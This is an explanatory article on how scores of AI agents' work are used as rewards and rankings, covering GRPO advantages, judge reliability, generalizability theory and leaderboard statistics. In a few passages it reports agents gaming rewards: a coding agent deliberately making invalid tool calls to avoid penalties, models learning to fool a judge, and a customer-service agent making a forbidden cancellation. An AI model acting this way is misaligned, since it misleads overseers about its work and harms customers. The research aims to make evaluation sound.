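# Rating and reinforcing AI agents on heterogeneous tasks: when a performance signal is valid enough to reward

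## Performance signals, rewards and what each has to get right

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions so that it can carry out a job in many steps. A performance signal is any score of an agent's work, such as a manager's rating of a memo, a test suite's acceptance or rejection of a piece of code, a verdict from a second language model (a model judge), or a customer's complaint. Developers use many of these signals as rewards in training, where a high score makes the behaviour that produced it more likely and a low score makes it less likely. A score can describe past work reasonably well and still be a bad reward, and agents now do such different jobs that no single measure suits them all.

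In its first week at a small company, an AI agent might fix a bug in the order software, summarise a forty-page supply contract for the director, and reconcile the month's bank statement with the ledger. The repaired code either passes the software's test suite (1) or fails it (0). A lawyer reads the summary and marks it from 1 to 5. A script compares the reconciled ledger with the bookkeeper's version and reports the percentage of entries that match.

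Real jobs often come with fewer ways to check the result. *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) reports that only 28% of small fixes to popular Python projects on GitHub came with tests. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, point out that desktop programs seldom give any machine-readable sign that a task is complete. They instead used a model that looks at the final screenshot and the instruction and answers yes or no. Sometimes users supply the signal. In *Real-time RL for Composer*, Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes training its coding agent on people's reactions to the agent's everyday work.

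### Four uses of a score

The least demanding thing to do with a score is to watch it. If the company plots the weekly results, a test suite that lets too much through will still show a drop when the agent gets worse, provided the leniency stays constant. Choosing between two agents asks for a bit more. Over two hundred jobs the errors on single jobs largely cancel, and a bias does no harm as long as it favours neither agent. (A judge with a taste for long answers fails that condition as soon as one agent is wordier than the other.)

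Scores can also select examples to train on. Developers sample many attempts, each a complete run of the agent at one task, and train the model to imitate those with good scores. If a bad attempt scores well, the model is trained to imitate it too. However, *DeepSeekMath* (2024) observes that this kind of training does not teach the model to avoid the rejected attempts, and that it gives every accepted attempt the same weight.

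A score used to pick the best of several attempts at the same task must distinguish between those attempts, and the usual check, correlation across all answers, can miss a failure to do so. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, took 5,000 prompts with four answers each and had a model judge score every answer. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47, which many teams would accept. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the answer the judge scored highest achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have. The overall correlation is higher because both sets of scores are low on prompts where every answer is poor, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Landesberg thinks the overall correlation can still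 be appropriate for comparing whole models over many prompts.

Reinforcement, the fourth use, is the most demanding. It needs the same ranking of attempts within a task, but it also trains the agent towards whatever scored highly, including attempts that scored highly by mistake. Training changes the outputs being scored, so an estimate of the scores' accuracy from before training describes outputs that the agent may no longer produce.

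Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned two kinds of model judge to imitate a larger judge, their gold standard. One kind reasoned in writing before scoring, and the other scored immediately. The two agreed with the gold standard to a similar degree on a fixed set of answers, but had very different effects when used as rewards. Models trained with the direct scorers earned ever higher marks from those judges, while their marks from the gold standard began to fall. Models trained with the reasoning judges earned high marks from the gold standard, but they had learned to fool it too.

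### One training step

The bug fix illustrates how training uses a score to change the agent. The procedure below is Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced for mathematics problems. The policy is the agent's current way of behaving, which training changes.

Developers restore the order software to its broken state and give the agent the same bug several times. Because the model picks its words partly at random, the attempts differ. Four attempts are enough for an illustration; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, and Liu and colleagues used 8. The test suite scores each one. The developers then take the average score of the group, the group baseline, subtract it from each attempt's score, and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage:

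Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is the score of attempt i, r̄ is the mean of the group's scores and s is their standard deviation. Suppose two attempts pass and two fail, so that the scores are 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5. Each score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out as +1, +1, −1, −1. (This is the population standard deviation, which *PearlVLA* (2026), a method for training robot-control models, specifies. Dividing by three instead of four under the square root gives ±0.87, with the same signs.)

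Training then raises the probability of everything the agent wrote and did in the two passing attempts and lowers it for the two failing ones. In the basic version, every token, or word fragment, in an attempt gets the same advantage. If a passing attempt included ten minutes of pointless searching, the searching is reinforced as much as the line that repaired the bug. To keep each update small, clipping limits how much the training objective can gain from changing any token's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference copy.

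| Scores of the four attempts | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When every attempt in a group gets the same score, the group adds nothing to the update. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) stresses that this is true however many of the attempts were wrong. A reward therefore has to distinguish between attempts, so *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures how often judges tie two attempts in a group and how often they give a whole group the same score. Landesberg's judge gave equal scores to about two thirds of the pairs it scored, even though its scale ran from 0 to 100.

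The same table shows the effect of one scoring mistake. If all four attempts left the bug in place, correct scoring would produce no update. But if the tests missed the flaw in one of them, the mistaken 1 would move the group from the bottom row to the middle one, and the defective attempt would receive +1.73, the largest push in the table. The arithmetic cannot detect this error. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledged that training methods of its day relied fully on the reward, and it noted that about 20% of the labels in one carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps were wrong.

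### Kinds of scoring error

That mistaken 1 is a false positive, meaning bad work that gets a good score. A false negative is the opposite error, as when a checker rejects a correct answer of "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Sumyk and Kosovan consider false positives more harmful because they reinforce failed attempts, whereas false negatives mainly make rewards scarcer and learning slower.

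Errors also differ in what triggers them. A random error does not depend on anything in the work beyond whether the work is truly good or bad. If the bookkeeper ticks the wrong box one time in twenty, whatever the ledger looks like, the agent cannot cause the mistake. An exploitable error is a false positive triggered by a feature of the work that the agent can learn to produce. For example, *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), includes model judges that approved an answer consisting of a single colon. From 58 studies, they conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate, because random errors mostly slow learning, while exploitable ones can stall it or wreck the policy.

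Cursor discarded attempts in which the agent made an invalid tool call (a malformed request to run a command or read a file). The agent learned to make such calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded attempt got no score, while a failure would have been penalized. This case falls just outside the definitions above, since no bad work got a good score. Rules about which attempts to score are part of the reward, whether or not anyone designed them that way.

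### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would persist if someone scored the same work again under equivalent conditions. Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusions people draw from it or the uses they make of it. A highly reliable score can still have low validity.

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), a model judge twice read the transcripts of 2,160 conversations in which an agent handled airline and retail requests from a simulated customer. Its two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. The judge agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time. Two people then labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. With this sample weighted to represent the whole set, the judge matched their labels for task correctness 58.4% of the time, while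 passing every conversation would have matched 56.8%. Nearly all the judge's errors were false positives. In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancelled it, the chat ended politely, and the judge passed the work.

The 98.2% agreement makes the judge look somewhat better than it is. Im's counts imply that the judge passed about 96% of the conversations, and two judges passing conversations at random at that rate would agree about 92% of the time. This is why reliability concerns variation in scores rather than raw agreement. The judge was also a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and Im was one of the two labellers. But even the strongest judge in the study passed 6 of the 11 labelled conversations in which the agent had made a forbidden change to the database.

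Other judges show the same combination. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the judge with the highest repeatability (0.992) was among the most likely to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Adding raters does not help if they all share the distortion. Caban argues in *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) that a panel in perfect agreement about a distorted input has reliably measured the wrong thing. Automatic checks can be as consistent and as wrong as these judges. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks.

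The same test result can be valid for one use and not for another. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, which studies what AI agents can do, had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written bug fixes, nearly all of which had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing fixes, even after METR allowed for noise in their decisions. Some had bugs or broke other code, and others did not meet the project's standards. The agents, from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise after review as a human contributor would, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of mergeable work. A pass is reasonable evidence that the code meets the tests, but much weaker evidence that the company's own developers would accept Monday's fix.

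### What unlike tasks change

Heterogeneous tasks differ in kind, difficulty and standard of success, so they provide little of the repetition that measurement normally relies on. A company closes its March accounts only once, for example, and a single score for that job cannot show whether a low score is due to a poor agent, a hard month or an off day for the scorer. Estimating how much of a score reflects the agent takes repeated measurements. Training on groups of attempts at the same task restores some repetition, but this is more practical for some tasks than others. Broken software is easy to restore eight times so that the agent can attempt the same fix again, but a lawyer is unlikely to read eight summaries of every forty-page contract.

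A pass from the test suite, a 4 from the lawyer and a 93% match in the ledger are also not on a common scale. The group baseline avoids part of this problem by comparing each attempt only with others at the same task, although dividing by the standard deviation has side effects once training mixes many tasks. Each scorer also marks only one kind of task, so if the contract marks are low, we can't tell from the marks alone whether the agent is weak at contracts or the lawyer is a harsh marker.

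Standards of success also differ, and not only between professions. Whether a ledger balances can be checked to the cent, but whether code is acceptable is less clear-cut. When METR resubmitted human-written patches that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Im's two labellers read the same policy document and met to align their criteria, but they agreed in only 74% of conversations on whether the agent had complied.

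Evidence that a score is valid for one kind of job is weak evidence that it is valid for another. Even within customer service, Im's judge agreed with the database check in 48.8% of one agent model's airline conversations and 68.3% of another model's retail conversations. Sumyk and Kosovan's screenshot judge had different error rates on macOS, Windows and Linux, so they estimated the rates separately for each operating system before using the judge's verdicts as rewards.

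## How much of a score reflects the agent

Suppose the small company tries out a second agent for a month, and it averages 3.9 out of 5 on its jobs while the first agent averages 3.5. The second agent may be better, or it may have had easier jobs, a kinder reviewer, better tools or good luck. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for educational and psychological tests, is a way of estimating how much each of these contributes. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, by Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, treats a performance score as a sample from all the combinations of task, occasion, rater and method that an assessor could have chosen. Reliability then depends on how much the result would change with a different sample.

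### Splitting a score into parts

For an AI agent, a simple version of the theory writes each score as a sum:

score = overall average + agent + task + agent–task fit + rater + scaffold + luck of the run

The agent part is how far the agent's average score, over all the tasks and raters that might have come up, would lie above or below the overall average. The task part is how easy the task is for all agents. Fit is how much better or worse an agent does on a task than its general level and the task's difficulty would predict, as when a strong all-round agent is bad at reading contracts. The rater part is how severe or lenient the rater is. Luck is whatever would change if the same agent did the same task again, and in practice it also includes scoring mistakes and anything else the sum leaves out.

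The scaffold needs its own term only when someone wants to compare the underlying models. If the company is choosing between complete agents, the scaffold's effect is part of the agent's effect.

Nobody can read these parts off a single score. But if agents, tasks and raters recur in different combinations, an analyst can estimate how much each part varies. Brennan (2025), in *Generalizability Theory*, divides the work into a G study, which estimates the variances, and a D study, which uses them to design an efficient procedure, for example with more tasks and fewer raters. The reliability coefficient is the agent's share:

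Eρ² = σ²(agent) / [σ²(agent) + σ²(error)]

Here σ²(agent) is the variance of the agents' long-run averages, and σ²(error) is the variance of everything else that could change the comparison. Averaging over n tasks divides the error variance by n, as long as every part of the error is drawn independently for each task.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent part of a score has a variance of 0.10 and everything else together has a variance of 0.90. The reliability is then 0.10 with one task, 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.09) or about 0.53 with ten, and about 0.82 with forty. Now suppose that 0.45 of the 0.90 is task difficulty and that all the agents do the same tasks. Task difficulty cancels when we subtract one agent's score from another's, which leaves 0.45 of error instead of 0.90.

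| Number of tasks | Each agent does its own tasks | All agents do the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

A rater's severity cancels in the same way if one rater scores every agent. Agent–task fit and luck do not cancel, because they differ between agents on the same task. Ordinary work looks more like the middle column, because a company rarely has two agents reconcile the same ledger. The middle column also assumes that tasks are assigned at random. If the manager gives the hard jobs to the agent she trusts more, that agent's average will be too low however many jobs it does, unless someone adjusts for difficulty.

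Giving agents the same tasks helps only in comparing them. If the company wants to know whether an agent gets 90% of ledger entries right, an easy month raises every agent's figure, and no comparison removes that effect. *Medical education assessment* makes the same distinction for students: the error in a ranking includes only the interactions between students and test conditions, while the error in an absolute score also includes the effects of the conditions themselves. In an example from the National Council on Measurement in Education's *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), people contribute a variance of 0.25, interactions 0.09, and the tasks' and raters' own effects another 0.03. The coefficient is 0.74 for ranking people and 0.68 for their absolute scores.

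Some error remains no matter how many tasks are run. If 0.05 of the 0.90 in the middle column came from how well each model suits the one scaffold that runs every task, forty tasks would give a reliability of about 0.58 instead of 0.82 for ranking the models. Even unlimited tasks could not raise it above 0.10 / 0.15, or 0.67.

### What agent leaderboards can rank

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated these variances for real agents. Their main dataset, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from Princeton, contains 29,923 attempts at 1,117 tasks from nine benchmarks. The tasks include finding gyms with early classes, reproducing the results of scientific papers, fixing software and helping airline customers. The data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting the same language model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. Most combinations are missing.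 Only nine models attempted all nine benchmarks, and each benchmark had two or three scaffolds.

Because every result is a pass or a fail, Hardy and colleagues applied the sum of parts to the log-odds of passing instead of the score itself. The log-odds are ln[p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability that a given model in a given scaffold solves a given task. They treated each part as a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and estimated the variances of those distributions. Their Bayesian method starts from weak assumptions about how large the variances might be and produces thousands of sets of variances that are plausible given the data. They computed the reliability for each set, so limited data give a wide range of estimates instead of a falsely precise one.

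For ranking models within one benchmark, the coefficient is:

Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(IM)/nᵢ + σ²(MA)/nₐ + σ²(e)/(nᵢnₐ)]

M stands for the model, IM for the fit between task and model, MA for the fit between model and scaffold, and e for the remaining noise. The design has nᵢ tasks and nₐ scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks two of the three error terms but does not change σ²(MA)/nₐ. To rank complete model–scaffold systems, Hardy and colleagues moved the scaffold's own effect and the model–scaffold fit into the numerator, because a buyer of the whole system benefits from both.

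| Benchmark | Tasks | Reliability for systems | Reliability for models | Models, with unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
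| GAIA | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

The same scores rank systems with a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994, but models with only 0.148 to 0.841. Adding unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise the reliability for models by at most 0.097. Of the nine tests, Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, ranks models least reliably despite having 300 tasks, while CORE-Bench Hard ranks them most reliably with 45.

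*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) gives a small example of how a scaffold can change a ranking. On 15 retail customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied at 0.667 with one scaffold, but with another GPT-4o fell to 0.400 and Haiku to 0.467. (On 15 tasks with one attempt each, that gap is a single task.)

The high figures for systems seem fairly safe for this pool, which mixes strong and weak systems, but they don't mean that a leaderboard can separate two neighbours. The low figures for models are less certain because they depend on scaffold effects, which were measured with only two or three scaffolds per benchmark. On AssistantBench, the Bayesian estimate of the share of variance due to scaffolds is 18%, while a conventional estimate with the same formula is zero. On Online-Mind2Web, agreement between model rankings under two different scaffolds has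 a central estimate of 0.151 and a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared five models on four benchmarks with four scaffolds and reported a coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. The paper says that its data could not distinguish useless from very good.

Reliability also depends on which models are being compared. When the models are nearly equal, σ²(M) is small and the coefficient is low, even if the test is excellent. Here too, rankings are more reliable than absolute scores. Hardy and colleagues found that none of the nine benchmarks had enough signal for reliable absolute scoring.

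Spreading tasks over more benchmarks improves reliability more than adding tasks from the same benchmark. For ranking models on agent work in general, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 from a single benchmark and 0.75 from the same number of tasks spread over all nine. A rough calculation from their estimates shows why. On the log-odds scale, the variance is about 0.61 for lasting differences between models, 0.27 for the fit between model and benchmark, 0.13 for the fit between model and scaffold, and 0.30 for the combination of all three. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the reliability is 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or about 0.46. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises the reliability to about 0.76. A second dataset, with tasks from 13 benchmarks (three of which overlap with the nine), showed the same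 pattern. Using more benchmarks can also save money, because about 14 tasks from each of the nine would still give a reliability of about 0.71, at a cost of $8,144 instead of more than $47,000 for the full set.

For a company whose agent does many kinds of work, a hundred varied jobs are better evidence of general ability than a hundred bug fixes. If the agent will only ever fix bugs, the company also wants to know how well it suits that work in particular, which a varied test would average out.

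### The same agent on the same task

Hardy and colleagues had almost no repeated attempts with the same model, scaffold and task, so they could not separate luck from the other leftover noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected such repeats in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested every combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperature settings, which control how random the choice of each token is. They ran each combination ten times on the 500 bug fixes of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of the ten runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

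Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model should always choose the most probable token, did not remove the variation. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences, and these grow. In one pair of attempts, the agent's first 93 tokens were identical, but then it searched a single file in one attempt and a whole directory in the other. In the first attempt, it eventually put its change in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the second it fixed the bug.

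Bjarnason and colleagues found that an agent's score typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, a developer needs about nine runs of each agent to detect a real improvement of 2 points, and 36 to detect an improvement of 1 point. Both figures assume the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The models tested were open-weight and weaker than the current frontier, so the exact numbers may not apply to stronger models.

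The spread is only 1.5 points because averaging over 500 tasks cancels much of the luck on individual tasks. One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks with that standard deviation. If luck on one task is independent of luck on another, the variance due to luck on a single task is about 500 × 0.015², or 0.11. The total variance of a pass/fail result with a 34.4% pass rate is 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. So roughly half of the variation in this agent's single results is luck, and the rest reflects lasting differences in which tasks it can solve. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes that developers routinely report this kind of split as an intraclass correlation.

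Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found a similar share in longer scientific work. Their agents had to find and operate specialist models for problems such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. They varied the instructions, the reasoning, whether the agent was asked to check its answer, the time limit and the underlying model, and ran each of the 432 configurations five times per task. Among attempts that made real progress on the three tasks where the specialist model was worth using, about 54% of the variance in scores came from repeating the same configuration. The rest came from differences between configurations, so the 54% depends on how much the 432 configurations differed. The amount of luck also varied a lot between tasks. Repeated attempts at classifying DNA sequences nearly always had the same outcome, either progress or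 none, while outcomes on the galaxy task were much less predictable.

In an extreme case from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.000 and 0.679 on the same office task from identical starting conditions. Other benchmarks report modest variation, but in averages over many tasks. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), complete reruns of two agents had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.7 percentage points. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), three runs of one agent differed most on the easy tasks, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. Such averages can be steady even when each single result is close to a coin toss, so a company that looks at one job at a time may see much more variation.

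Repeating tasks reduces the effect of luck on a score, but not the effect of agent–task fit. In the earlier illustration, suppose the 0.45 that remains with shared tasks is made up of 0.15 for fit and 0.30 for luck, including scoring slips. Running each of the ten tasks five times raises the reliability from 0.69 to about 0.83. Running fifty different tasks once each takes the same number of attempts and gives about 0.92. Repeats therefore make most sense when suitable new tasks are hard to find.

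### Why the top score usually disappoints

Reliability also tells us how much of an unusually good score to believe. If scores and long-run levels are roughly normally distributed, the best estimate is:

expected long-run score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

With a reliability of 0.4, an agent that scored two standard deviations above average should score only 0.8 standard deviations above average when tested again. Statisticians call this shrinkage. The expected score drops even though the agent hasn't changed, because a very high score is more likely when high ability coincides with good luck, and only the ability carries over to the next test.

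The agent with the top score on one test will usually do worse on a second. If twenty agents take a test with a reliability of 0.4, the top scorer will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, but only about 0.75 above it on a second test. The top scorer is still the best choice if every agent did the same amount of work under the same conditions.

When agents have done different numbers of jobs, the top scorer may not be the best choice. Suppose the variances are the same as in the earlier illustration and agents do their own tasks. One agent averages 0.60 above the mean over three jobs, and another averages 0.30 above it over forty. The reliabilities of these averages are 0.25 and 0.82, so the best estimates of the agents' true performance are 0.15 and 0.24 above the mean, and the second agent ranks higher. A leaderboard of raw averages tends to put agents with short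 records at both the top and the bottom.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a configuration that beat another by 0.054 on a group of tasks. Its advantage on one of those tasks was 0.300, and nobody had repeated the runs. The paper also warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results, which has the same effect as picking the winner of the twenty.

The Bayesian method of Hardy and colleagues automatically shrinks its estimates more where there is less data. When they fitted each benchmark separately, the data were so thin that the adjusted rankings barely resembled the published ones (rank correlations of 0.11 to 0.34). Fitting the benchmarks jointly, which uses a model's results on other benchmarks to steady its estimate on each one, gave correlations of 0.62 to 0.96. They then compared the joint estimates with four outside benchmarks, using a measure of rank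 agreement where 1 means the same order. The joint estimates averaged 0.79, while plain average scores averaged 0.46. This is encouraging, but each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and they could not rule out chance as the cause of the advantage on any single benchmark.

When a score is used to pick the best of several attempts, the chosen attempt also tends to be worse than its score suggests. Landesberg found a correlation of 0.27 between the judge's scores and the reference scores for answers to the same prompt. At that correlation, an answer that the judge placed two standard deviations above its rivals would, on average, be only about 0.54 standard deviations above them by the reference.

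### Ranking attempts instead of agents

In reinforcement, the competitors are attempts by the same agent at the same task. Agent, task, fit and scaffold are then identical for all of them, and the group baseline removes their effects. What remains is the part that a ranking of agents treats as luck. It has two components: real differences in the quality of the attempts, and errors in scoring them. For training, the real differences are the signal. The coefficient becomes:

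reliability for attempts = σ²(real differences between attempts) / [σ²(real differences between attempts) + σ²(scoring error)]

Measurement theory allows for this change of purpose. *Dependability of preservice clinical teaching scores using Generalizability Theory* separates the facets of differentiation, the things that a score should tell apart, from the facets of instrumentation, the conditions under which someone measures them. The same facet can have either role, depending on the decision. Two invented signals show how much the choice matters:

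| Source of variance | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Task difficulty | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Agent–task fit | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Real differences between attempts | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Scoring error | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Reliability for agents, ten shared tasks** | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| **Reliability for attempts at one task** | 0.83 | 0.17 |

A developer who knew only how well the two signals rank agents could not tell them apart. As rewards they are very different, since most of what B would reinforce within a group is scoring error. (Training averages over many attempts, which can offset some of this if the errors are random.)

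Conversely, a signal can be good for reinforcement but useless for comparing agents. Suppose each agent writes eight summaries of each of its own contracts, and a lawyer ranks each set of eight perfectly but gives no marks. Her rankings would be an excellent basis for reinforcing one summary over another. But every agent would get one first place and one last place per contract, however good its summaries were, so the rankings couldn't be used to compare agents.

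Variation between attempts is a nuisance in a leaderboard, but group-baseline training needs it. Bjarnason and colleagues report that when five of DeepSWE-preview's ten attempts at a task were picked at random, at least one succeeded 52.9% of the time and all five succeeded 15.5% of the time. About 37% of groups of five would therefore contain both successes and failures, and the other 63% would produce no training update. Devstral 2, a stronger and more consistent agent, solved 63.5% of the tasks with the simpler of the two scaffolds, and only about 27% of its groups would be mixed.

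To estimate the reliability for attempts, a developer has to score the same finished attempts more than once. *MM-ToolSandBox* ran its model judge three times over fixed records of two agents' work, and the success rates varied with standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. That is close to the variation between complete reruns, so some of the apparent luck in the agents' work may be inconsistency in the judge. Three runs are too few to estimate how much, and a success rate averaged over many tasks doesn't show how often the judge scored the same attempt differently.

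Rescoring reveals only errors that change from one scoring to the next. The coefficient treats a consistent bias, such as a judge's preference for long answers, as a real difference in quality. Low reliability for attempts is therefore a good reason not to use a signal as a reward, but high reliability is not enough to justify using it.

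## Putting scores from unlike tasks on one scale

Suppose agent A gets eight easy jobs and two hard ones in a month, and agent B gets two easy jobs and eight hard ones. In the long run, A succeeds at 90% of easy jobs and 40% of hard ones, while B succeeds at 95% and 50%. B is better at both kinds of work, but A's expected success rate for the month is 80% and B's is 59%.

| | Easy jobs | Hard jobs | Overall, as assigned | Overall, half easy and half hard |
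|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% (8 jobs) | 40% (2 jobs) | 80% | 65% |
| Agent B | 95% (2 jobs) | 50% (8 jobs) | 59% | 72.5% |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The usual fix is to weight both agents' results by the same mix of jobs, as in the last column. Here B wins under any mix. If A had been better at easy jobs, the winner would have depended on the mix, and the company would have needed to choose one that resembled its future work. The fix also requires someone to sort the jobs into easy and hard without looking at the results, and it requires several jobs of each kind, while a company with forty unlike jobs may have only one of each.

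### Comparing attempts within a task

The group baseline needs no sorting, because every attempt in a group faces the same task. Its main drawback is that the agent must repeat each task. When scores are pass or fail, much of that repetition is wasted, because a group produces no update if all its attempts get the same result. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is the agent's success rate on the task. With eight attempts, the chance is under 1% for a task the agent solves half the time, but 66% for one it solves 5% of the time. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that 44% of groups of eight would produce no update.

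Graded scores make it less likely that a whole group ties, but they also give the best of eight poor summaries a positive advantage, however poor it is.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the groups that do produce an update, the baseline is biased on hard and easy tasks. If an agent completes a task one time in ten, a mixed group of eight attempts contains at least one success, so its average score is at least 12.5%, and the average across all mixed groups is about 17.6%. Because the group's average serves as the baseline, the baseline is too high and successes earn too little credit. On a task with a 90% success rate, the baseline is too low and failures get too small a penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error. Yang and colleagues keep a running estimate of the model's success in earlier batches and use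 it to give hard tasks more weight and easy ones less, which improved results on five sets of mathematics problems.

The paper's title somewhat overstates the problem, because the baseline is right on average once the unanimous groups are included, as the paper acknowledges. Bay and Yearick also point out that subtracting the group average gives the correct average update, apart from a constant factor. The gains may therefore come more from the extra weight on hard tasks than from removing a bias.

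### Predicting the score of a task done once

If the lawyer will read only one summary of each contract, there is no group to average. Developers can instead predict the score before the work starts and reward the difference:

advantage = score − predicted score for this task

If this lawyer usually gives summaries of long supply contracts a 3.2, subtracting that average turns a 4 into +0.8. The same subtraction corrects the comparison of A and B. Suppose past records predict a 92.5% success rate on easy jobs and 45% on hard ones. A would then be expected to succeed on 8.3 of its ten jobs and averages 8.0, so its adjusted score is −0.3. B would be expected to succeed on 5.45 and averages 5.9, so its adjusted score is +0.45.

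Wrong predictions matter more for rating agents than for training them. If the prediction for contracts is too low, whichever agent does the contracts will look too good. In training, however, adding the same number to the score of every possible attempt at a task has no average effect on the policy. The probabilities of all the attempts must add up to one, so training cannot raise them all. In symbols, for any prediction b that does not depend on the attempt,

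E[(r − b) ∇ log π] = ∇ E[r]

where r is the score, π is the probability that the policy gives to the attempt, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters. A bad prediction makes individual updates noisier, so learning is slower, but it doesn't change where they point on average.

This holds only if the prediction uses nothing the agent did during the attempt. If the predictor is given the length of the finished summary and has learned that thorough summaries get higher marks, it will predict a high mark for a thorough one, and subtracting that prediction will remove credit the agent earned.

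The standard predictor is a value model, a second network trained to estimate the eventual score. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) notes that training one for a language model takes a lot of compute, so developers tend to prefer methods without one, such as group baselines. Prediction is also harder when tasks are unlike one another, because a value model learns from past scores and has few relevant ones for the first contract of its kind.

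### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of tasks from the same results that it uses to estimate ability. Its simplest member is the Rasch model:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

A many-facet Rasch model subtracts further terms, such as the rater's severity. Hardy and colleagues fitted models of this kind to agent leaderboards, with the scaffold as one of the facets.

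The model assumes that the gap between two agents in log-odds is the same on every task. In the opening example, B leads by 0.75 on easy jobs and by 0.41 on hard ones, so a single number describes the gap only roughly. The assumption fails badly when a strong agent is weak at one kind of work. The analyst can then add a term for agent–task fit, but estimating it takes more data. Other item response models also allow some tasks to separate strong agents from weak ones more sharply than others do.

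Difficulty and ability can be separated only if the data overlap. Suppose agent A only summarises contracts, which the lawyer marks, and agent B only reconciles ledgers, which the bookkeeper marks. If B's marks are higher, B may be the better agent, contracts may be the harder work, or the lawyer may be the harsher marker. All three explanations fit the marks equally well. Having B summarise some of the contracts would help, and so would adding a third agent that did some of each kind of work, provided that the raters overlapped as well. Hardy and colleagues warn that a Bayesian model will produce estimates even for groups of results with no link between them. Any comparison between those groups then comes entirely from the model's starting assumptions.

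A task that one agent does only once adds almost no information about that agent's ability, because the model can fit any result by adjusting the task's difficulty. The analyst has to estimate the difficulty from similar tasks instead, which again requires deciding which tasks are similar.

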